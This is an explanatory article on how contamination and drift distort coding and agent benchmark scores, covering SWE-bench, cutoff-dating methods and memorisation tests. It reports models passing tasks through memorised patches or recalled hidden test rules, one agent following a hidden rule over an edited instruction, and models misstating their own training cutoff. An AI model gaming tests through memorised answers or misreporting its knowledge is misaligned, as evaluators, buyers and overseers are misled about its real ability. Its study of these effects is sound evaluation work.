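# Benchmark contamination and temporal drift in coding and agent evaluations

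## How coding and agent benchmarks work, and how their scores lose meaning

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Coding benchmarks score programs or changes to programs. Agent benchmarks score what a model gets done over many steps using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. The score is usually the percentage of tasks completed, and people use it to compare models released months or years apart.

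That comparison works only if the same percentage keeps meaning the same thing, and often it doesn't. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the benchmark's tasks, their solutions or close derivatives of either. Temporal drift occurs when the meaning of a score changes because the world, the software or the models have changed since the tasks were written. Both are easiest to see in SWE-bench, for years the standard test of coding agents.

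### One task from SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned repairs that programmers had already made to open-source software into test questions. One question, django__django-11099, starts from a bug report, or issue, about Django, a Python framework for building websites. In the issue, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, the closing `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break could pass the check.

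The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood just before the fix, and it edits the files. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it on the tasks and grades the result. To grade an edit, the harness applies it and runs tests that the model has not seen.

The original human-written fix is called the gold patch. Here it changes two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. Any edit by a model that passes the tests counts, even if it differs from the gold patch.

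Those tests are of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once it is repaired. For example, the Linux distribution Debian archives many versions of Django's source, and in a release made after the repair, *test_validators.py* includes a name with a trailing line break among the usernames that Django must reject. Debian's copy from an earlier release has no such entry. The old code accepts the name, so the newer check fails until the pattern is corrected. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass both before and after the repair, and they catch edits that fix one thing and break another. The same file, for instance, checks that Django rejects a seven-character password when the minimum is eight, which the repair should not affect. A solution has to pass both sets.

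Grosse's report also proposed almost exactly the fix that Django's developers later made. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, cite a finding that the issue text gives away the solution in about a third of SWE-bench tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, answer that real bug reports often suggest a fix. A task like this is therefore still a fair sample of the work, though it is easier than it looks.

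Each SWE-bench task is a single public record. The dataset guide lists the issue text, the gold patch and the tests as fields of that record, and advises beside the patch, "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". This warning does not stop a program that gathers training data from collecting the patch along with the issue.

### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair, and dropped cases where no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the gold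 patch has about 33 lines. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of the projects' tests reject correct solutions because they were not written to grade other people's work. In one task from the scikit-learn library, a solution could pass only by issuing a warning with specific wording, although the issue never mentions a warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's creators to filter out flawed tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A task was removed if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.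 GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, which suggests that the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

The remaining 500 tasks cover a narrow range. Brand and Denain found that nearly half come from Django, and that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Scores also depend on the harness as well as the model. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one early set-up and 28.3% with a better one.

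### Contest problems and web tasks

Benchmarks built on programming contests don't use a repository. The model reads a self-contained puzzle with a few sample inputs and outputs, writes a program from scratch, and passes if the program gives the right output on a set of hidden inputs. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collected 511 such problems from three contest websites, with about 17 tests per problem, and tagged each problem with its contest date. It is a live benchmark, which means it keeps adding dated tasks so that evaluators can limit scoring to tasks newer than a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks also have dates, but nobody adds new tasks to the set of 500.

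Web-agent and computer-use benchmarks give the model a goal and a browser or a whole desktop, and the harness checks the model's answer or the final state of the machine. Some of these tasks depend on websites outside the evaluator's control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, reports a score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 that covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and labels the benchmark's version by date.

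### Five ways a score changes its meaning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of documents and code, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task. Jiang and colleagues count 24 models that used reinforcement learning among 39 representative models for fixing software issues released between February 2025 and May 2026. Benchmark tasks can enter the training data at either stage, and the automated methods that build new benchmarks from GitHub also build training sets. A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest data its developer says it used, although tests sometimes suggest that the effective cutoff is different.

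When people speak of contamination, they usually have training exposure in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment on the Django task above. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given no information about the task except its identifier, and it returned details of the issue and the gold patch, including the correct line numbers.

Run-time leakage occurs when an agent looks up the answer during the test. Django's repair is public, so an agent with web search or the project's full version history can find it even if the model hasn't memorized it. Evaluators normally prevent this by cutting off internet access and supplying only the code as it stood before the repair. Jiang and colleagues point out that this isolation doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

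Scores also lose meaning because the tasks stay fixed while programming work and websites change. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and one concerns moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3, a switch that most programmers finished long ago. A model may solve that issue, but the result becomes less relevant each year to the work programmers do. On live websites, a task that asks for the cheapest flight between two cities has a new correct answer every week, and an old answer key will mark that answer wrong.

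Changes in software or graders can move a score even when the task and the model stay the same. Some of the original SWE-bench tests fail under one version of Python and pass under another, regardless of the quality of the repair. Some grading changes are deliberate. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified OSWorld 2.0 tasks and grading, so OpenAI's launch page used scores from the official settings for its comparison. The number of tasks scored can also differ. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI covers only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch validated on its own machines.

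A benchmark saturates when models score near the top of its scale. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's documentation. The difference is two or three tasks, too few to rank one model above the other.

Those scores are also suspiciously high. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model that fails only 22 or 23 tasks out of 500 must have passed at least 59 of those 82. Either the engineers were too harsh, or models have information that the issue text does not contain. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely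 to solve it, because they had details that the tests require and the issue leaves out.

### What exposure does to the arithmetic

Suppose a model met a share *c* of the tasks in training. Call its true skill *s*, the rate at which it solves tasks it has never seen, and call its success rate on the exposed tasks *m*. Then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*s* + *cm*

With *s* = 60%, *c* = 20% and *m* = 95%, the unseen tasks contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48 points and the exposed ones 0.2 × 95 = 19, for a score of 67%. The seven points above *s* are inflation, the part of a score that comes from having seen the tasks or answers. Inflation equals *c*(*m* − *s*), so it grows with the share of exposed tasks and with the advantage that exposure gives on each.

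The formula is a simplification. It assumes that the exposed tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, and it treats exposure as all or nothing, when a model may have read the issue but not the patch, or only the release notes that mention the change. Even so, it shows why a reader cannot work backwards from a published number. A score of 67% supplies one equation with three unknowns, and very different models satisfy it:

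| Share exposed (*c*) | Success on exposed tasks (*m*) | True skill (*s*) | Observed score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| 10% | 94% | 64% | 67% | 3 points |
| 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% | 7 points |
| 50% | 74% | 60% | 67% | 7 points |
| 50% | 94% | 40% | 67% | 27 points |

Knowing *c* would narrow the range for true skill. Since *m* cannot exceed 100%, true skill must be at least (0.67 − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If 20% of the tasks were exposed, true skill would be between about 59% and 67%, assuming exposure does not hurt performance. If half were exposed, the minimum would fall to 34%. If 67% or more were exposed, the minimum would be zero, because the score could come entirely from exposed tasks.

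But *c* depends on the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect, and measuring *m* requires identifying the exposed tasks and scoring them separately. Experiments like the one on Gemini 3 Flash show that a model has seen some of the tasks, so *c* is above zero, but they do not determine the value of either number. A model that fails to recite a patch may still have learned from it.

Exposure can also reverse a ranking. A model with a true skill of 64% and no exposure scores 64%, so it ranks below the model in the worked example, which is less skilled but scores 67%.

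### Who relies on the scores

Developers feature coding and agent benchmark scores prominently in their product launches. They routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same.

Benchmarks also inform safety decisions. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking when a model's abilities become dangerous. Errors in either direction do harm. In 2024 the company's main worry was that broken tasks made models look less capable than they were, which could hide a risk. Inflated scores can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

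GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also tested it on vulnerabilities from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original test and 5.5% on the newer vulnerabilities. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI still placed Astra at the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on evidence that included attacks using previously unknown vulnerabilities.

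Buyers see benchmark scores next to prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) announced new benchmark records and a 20% price cut for enterprises and developers in a single sentence. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists the model at 65 on the firm's index of benchmarks, against a median of 40 for comparable models. Its price per token (the unit of text used for billing) is four times the median. A company that chooses a model by these figures may be paying more for a score that is inflated by a few points. The company's own code is probably private, so a Django patch the model has memorised won't help with it.

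## Finding out how recent a model's knowledge is

A tester who can't tell which tasks were in a model's training data can still choose tasks that appeared after that data ends. Training can't have included those tasks, so prior exposure can't inflate the score. But it is hard to find out when the data ends. Developers publish more than one kind of date, tests often produce a different one, and a model asked about its own cutoff may give the wrong date.

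### The dates a tester may have

Some developers publish both a training cutoff, the stated end of the training data, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, which can be months earlier. Anthropic defines the latter as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For example, Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but gives January 2025 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. One likely reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months it covers. The model may still have been trained on a bug fix from June 2025, even if it knows little about that month's news.

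A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that it knows a given kind of material, so one model can have different effective cutoffs for news, Wikipedia and software. The release date is the day the developer made the model available. Post-training data also has its own latest date, which the developer may not publish.

The term "knowledge cutoff" can mean either of the first two dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* uses it for the end of the training data and gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of specifications, uses it for the reliable date and gives February 2025 for the same model. A tester who mistook February for the end of the training data would treat tasks from the next five months as new, even though the model may have seen them in training.

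### What developers publish for the models of late 2026

The dates in the table come from the developers' own pages. For Anthropic's newest models, the source is Anthropic's *Models overview*, which lists one date per model. The corresponding column on the Fable 5.1 page gives the reliable date, so these models' training data may run later than June. For both the reliable date and the date the training data ends, Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a site with reports on each model.

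| Model | Released | Published date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | Reliable knowledge |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | Reliable knowledge |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | Reliable knowledge |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | Reliable knowledge and training data |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | "Knowledge cutoff" |
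| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | "Knowledge cutoff" |

The two kinds of date can be the same, as they are for Fable 5.1, whose training data ends about two months before its release. OpenAI gives a single date for GPT-6 Astra, about four months before its release.

A model's stated cutoff may not apply to all of its knowledge. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's official description, Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge stops 14 months earlier, at January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. It does not name these domains. The company's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which describes an earlier model in the series, also gives March 2026 but has no such warning. Programming may be one of the domains with newer knowledge, so a tester who wants unseen tasks has to use the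 later date.

### Dating a model by how well it predicts old pages

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs without looking at the training data. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens,

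perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. If the model gives every actual token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each one 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Text that a model met in training, or text very like it, tends to have low perplexity.

The method compares versions of the same pages:

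1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and download a version of each one for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the averages so that the lowest month is 0 and the highest is 1, which makes the curves of different models comparable.
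5. Take the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Since the pages are the same every month, differences between months come from the age of the text, not its subject. The low point is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of likely dates. The results stayed reliable with far fewer pages, until the number fell to around 50. Smaller models gave noisier curves, but the low point was in the same place.

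Three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, had the lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from March 2020. This matches their documentation, since their public training dataset included a copy of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama, a later open model, had the lowest perplexity on versions from the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

To explain the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for text resembling the Wikipedia pages, and matched each passage they found to the closest monthly version of the page. They identified two causes.

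Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, misses some copies. Copies of a page survived when they differed only in spacing or citation numbering, and some exact copies survived too. One dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Old versions of a page can therefore outnumber the recent version that the developer added on purpose.

The second cause is that new web crawls contain old pages. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically publishes large collections of web pages. A collection from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages dating back to 2016. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

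A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this account. The standard training data contained the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which gave the curve a sharp low point at that month. When the developers removed the repeats, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

RedPajama also shows that a model may have seen benchmark tasks from after its effective cutoff. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was 2019, but its training data included the 2023 pages, so a tester who treated everything after 2019 as unseen would have been wrong by more than three years. This can happen because the method finds the version that a model matches best, and newer material can be present in smaller amounts.

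### Dating a model with questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires the probability a model gives each token of a text, which companies that offer models only as an online service often withhold. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models questions about news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft roughly 8,400 questions from them. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. An example is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of a public holiday.

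The model under test must give a short answer or reply that it does not know. Another model grades each reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, the grader agreed well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). The PELT algorithm then searches for sudden drops in the scores over time. It divides the timeline into segments in which scores lie close to their average, with a penalty for each extra division so that random ups and downs don't count as drops.

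For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly downloadable weights, the algorithm found one drop, in September 2023. The average score was 0.72 before the drop and 0.19 after it. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, gives June 2024, and its developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, gives 1 June 2024. The detected date is therefore about nine months earlier than OpenAI's declared cutoff, and the model's own answer is more than two and a half years earlier.

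OpenAI's date could still be right. The model scored poorly even on news from before September 2023, and thin coverage of the following months in its training data could explain the drop. The score of 0.19 on later news could include some real knowledge, though guesses and grading errors also earn points. Pęzik and colleagues examined another model's answers about 252 events after its cutoff and found that 20 answers had received full marks.

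Some models' knowledge declines in stages. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the stages may reflect separate phases of training. They find that the second drop closely matches a declared cutoff of January 2025, but that date is Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff for the model. Its training cutoff is March 2025, so the test missed the last months of data.

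### Why the model's own answer is weak evidence

A model has no record of its training to consult. It generates an answer about its cutoff as it does any other answer, from patterns in its training data and from whatever reply its developer trained it to give. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, is also the declared cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so the model may have picked up the date from text about its predecessor. Pęzik and colleagues also think post-training may have made the model too cautious about its knowledge.

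When models misstate their own cutoff, they tend to give a date that is too early, which can let tasks they have already seen into a test. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models whose developers had declared a cutoff date. Six models gave the same month as their developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date. Grok-4 gave late 2023, about a year before the date its developer, xAI, had declared. Using that answer would have let a year of possibly familiar tasks into the test.

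Refusals are unreliable for a similar reason. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data includes later events. A model that refuses to discuss May's news might still be able to reproduce a code change from that month.

### How newer tasks get in after the stated date

Post-training can use material that did not exist when the developer gathered the pretraining data. Suppose a company stops collecting web pages in June and spends August rewarding the model for fixing recent GitHub issues. The model may then have been trained on repairs from July but not on July's news. A test built from news reports or Wikipedia would miss this later training data.

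Published descriptions seldom make clear whether a model's post-training used data from after its stated training cutoff. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through substantial post-training and that its training data may include user feedback, bug reports and text generated by other models. The description gives no separate dates for this material. The stated cutoff may cover it, but a tester can't assume so unless the developer confirms it.

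Tests sometimes detect knowledge from after a model's declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose declared cutoff is September 2021, and found one drop in that month and another in April 2022. If all of the model's data had ended in September, there should have been no second drop. Later training is a plausible explanation, although the test can't identify the source of the later knowledge.

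### Choosing a safe date

The tester first has to date each task by when any part of its answer became public, which can be long before the software's developers accepted the fix. In the Django example, the original bug report already contained almost exactly the right fix, so the task dates from the report.

The tester next collects the model's dates. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025, a training cutoff of August 2025 and a release date of 24 November 2025. When a developer gives only a month, the tester should count the whole month as covered. The table shows how many months of tasks each date leaves, on launch day and at the start of December 2026.

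| Date used | First usable tasks | Tasks available at launch | Tasks available in December 2026 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable cutoff | 1 June 2025 | 6 months | 18 months | Three months of tasks fall within the stated training data |
| Training cutoff | 1 September 2025 | 3 months | 15 months | Post-training may have used newer tasks |
| Release date | 25 November 2025 | None | 12 months | The developer may have changed the model since release |

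The reliable cutoff is the wrong date for this purpose, because Anthropic states that the training data extends three months past it. That date is meant as a guide to how far users can trust the model's knowledge of events.

The training cutoff is the practical choice at launch, because no tasks have appeared since the release date. It is also reasonable later if the developer confirms that the date covers post-training. Otherwise the tester should treat the result as provisional and repeat the test once enough tasks have appeared after the release.

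The release date is safer for a score that will support a published ranking or a decision about risk. It is also the date to use when the developer gives no training cutoff, or gives one without explaining what it covers. For Opus 4.5, using the release date instead of the training cutoff excludes 85 days of tasks. On a benchmark that gains 50 tasks a month, that would be about 140 tasks, or 19% of those the training cutoff would allow by December 2026. Most testers can do without these tasks a year after launch, but in the first weeks too few may remain to be worth scoring.

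Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date is a firm limit only for models with downloadable weights, because a company can change a model it runs on its own servers. The tester therefore needs a fixed version. Anthropic states that its models with the same snapshot date in their names are identical everywhere and do not change. If a company offers only a name that can point to a newer model, the tester should use the date of the latest update, or the date of the test if the company does not announce updates.

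An effective cutoff can justify moving the chosen date later, but never earlier. If tests show that a model has knowledge from after its stated cutoff, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stated date is too early to be safe. If they find a drop nine months before the stated cutoff, as with GPT-OSS-120B, the stated date still applies, because the model may have been trained on tasks from those months without learning much of the news.

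A comparison between models has to use tasks published after the latest safe date among them. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, so if release dates serve as the safe dates, a comparison with Opus 4.5 run in December 2026 can use only about three months of tasks. A test of Opus 4.5 alone could use twelve months of tasks.

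## Testing whether a model remembers the tasks

A model doesn't necessarily remember a task that appeared before the safe date. The task's text may never have reached the training data, or the model may have learned nothing usable from it. Tests for memory differ mainly in the access they need. The most direct ones search the training data, others need the model's weights or the probabilities it gives to each token, and the rest need only prompts.

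### Searching the training text

When the training data is public, a tester can search it for the tasks. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public datasets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, the standard coding benchmarks before SWE-bench. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems and the test portion of MBPP has 500. Most ask for one short Python function.

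Copies of a program often differ in spacing or in the names of variables, so the search used two measures of similarity. The first, Levenshtein similarity, counts the single-character changes that turn one text into another and adjusts for length. The second comes from Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming courses, which compares the grammatical structure of two programs and ignores the names. On both scales, 100 is a perfect match. Searching just the Stack's Python files for the MBPP solutions would take about 520,000 hours of processor time by the researchers' estimate, so they worked in stages:

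1. Compare each reference solution with every stretch of the same length in the relevant training files.
2. Keep the 500 stretches with the most similar spelling.
3. Run Dolos on those 500.
4. Take the higher of the two scores for each stretch, and count the solution as seen if any stretch scores 100.

By this rule, the Pile contained 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions. The Stack contained 20.8% and 18.9% respectively, even though its makers had tried to remove both benchmarks by matching text.

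StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions had a perfect match in the Stack and 33.8% of the others. The 104 might have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues also tested CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, where only two of the 104 solutions appear. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the problems were hard for a model trained on almost none of their solutions. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

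All the terms of the inflation formula are known here, which is rare. With *c* = 20.8%, *m* = 71.2% and *s* = 33.8%, the formula gives StarCoderBase's actual MBPP score of 41.6%. The inflation is 0.208 × (71.2 − 33.8), or about 7.8 points. If the 104 problems were harder than the rest, as CodeGen-NL's results suggest, the real inflation was larger.

The search produces false matches and also misses real ones. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more. Dolos gave a perfect score to a function in the Stack that has the same structure but counts the numbers that are zero or less. The search also misses correct solutions that differ from the reference, and it covered only part of each dataset, so it would miss a Java version of the same function. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes an indirect form of contamination. Developers train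 models on code that other models have generated, and that code can include benchmark content that no longer matches the original text.

### Inferring what was in the training data

When a model's training data isn't public, membership inference tries to determine from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in that data. The simplest version treats unusually low perplexity as a sign of memorisation, but code that follows common programming patterns can also have low perplexity, even if the model was never trained on that particular program. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier perplexity-based detector was right only 40–50% of the time, no better than chance.

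Their own detector, CGMIA, learns what memory looks like from a model whose training they control:

1. Take two equal groups of benchmark tasks and train a "shadow" model further on one group only.
2. Have the shadow model solve the tasks in both groups.
3. For each answer, record its perplexity, the tests it passes, its similarity to the reference solution and a numerical representation of both programs' content.
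4. Train a classifier to tell from these records which group a task belongs to.
5. Give the same tasks to the model under test, and let the classifier judge its answers.

The researchers tried CGMIA on StarCoder-7B, whose training data contains 108 known tasks from the APPS benchmark. It identified more than 65% of them, so it may have missed about a third. This was a favourable case because CGMIA uses test results as evidence, and StarCoder-7B solved those tasks 4.9 times as often as the others.

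Detecting a task that appeared once, early in a large model's training, is likely to be harder, because the shadow model had just been trained on its tasks and the main experiments used small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Riddell and colleagues note that detection from output probabilities mostly works when the training data contains several copies of a text, and is unreliable when it contains one. CGMIA also needs token probabilities, which OpenAI and Google provide through some of their services.

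### Letting a base model keep writing

A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. It has learned to continue text, so it keeps writing after it answers a question unless the harness stops it. Qin, Xie and colleagues used this to extract test items from four base models with public weights in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). They showed each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, turned off the signals that normally end an answer, and let it write until it reached a length limit. Then they compared everything after the answer with the rest of the benchmark.

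When asked to solve problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its full description and reference solution. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble".

A task counted as a match only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer together, with differences only in spacing and capital letters. Text in the prompt could not count as a match. The table gives the results for HumanEval. Its last column is calculated from the others and is approximate.

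| Base model | Tasks reproduced | HumanEval score | Score with reproduced tasks marked wrong | Success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 75% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 89% |

HumanEval has been public for years, and all four developers could have collected it from the web, so the gap between reproduction rates of 9.1% and 96.3% suggests that they treated public benchmarks very differently. ERNIE also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek's model reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

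Qin and colleagues compute an Anti-Hack score by marking reproduced tasks wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowered ERNIE's score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's score fell by only 1.5 points. The Anti-Hack score can understate a model's skill because it gives no credit for reproduced tasks that the model could have solved unaided. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six tasks that it did not reproduce, and MiMo solved about 98% of its remaining 43. Their training may have included those tasks too, and HumanEval is easy by current standards, but ERNIE's Anti-Hack score of 3.7% on that benchmark still badly understates what it can do.

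A model can also reproduce benchmark text it has never seen. WinoGrande consists of sentence pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that reads one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two that reproduced very little on other benchmarks.

### Asking for the patch

People testing a finished commercial model can usually only prompt it. In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the same details out of the other model. It could change its instructions and questions after each reply and write the first words of the other model's answer.

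After every turn, a judge model recorded how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination on a scale from none to strong. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so a second judge checked the strong cases for hints. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published. These cases show that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many.

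One of the published cases concerns a Django function that checks login details. It queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue's title, and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds:

`if username is None or password is None:`
`return`

The fragment did not mention passwords, so the second half of the condition is the best evidence of memory. OpenAI describes the reply as the exact gold patch. The added lines match exactly, but GPT-5.2 put them at the top of the function, while the gold patch puts them after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. Applied as written, GPT-5.2's version would reject users whose username is passed under another name.

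Another case came from an ordinary attempt at one of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. The task's hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. The knowledge probably came from Django's release notes, so the model may not have seen the benchmark or the patch.

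Qin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a newer agent. They repeated a test that Schaeffer and Räuker had devised for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges, although none of them appear in the task description.

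Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. Some of the cases the automatic judge counted may have been good guesses, since a model could know the usual vocal ranges from music textbooks. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the newer model kept following the rule. If it had been guessing from general knowledge, it should have followed the new instruction instead.

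### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models to name the file that needed changing, rather than to write a patch. The models were given only the project's name and the text of the issue, without the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a file from the gold patch for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

That figure means little without a comparison, because an experienced Django programmer could often guess the file too. The researchers therefore built 245 similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects: Jupyter Notebook, Celery, aiohttp, SciPy, NumPy, PyTorch and pandas. Models have very likely seen much of the code from these projects too. The best accuracy on these tasks was 53% in the paper's text and 56% in its chart. But projects are laid out differently, so a file in PyTorch may be harder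 to guess than one in Django.

A second comparison avoids this problem by using 217 issues from SWE-bench's own projects, most of them newer than the benchmark. Some issues mention a file or an import outright, so the researchers also reported results without them. With those issues removed, o3 was right for 70% of SWE-bench Verified, 50% of the mostly newer issues and 47% of the tasks from other projects.

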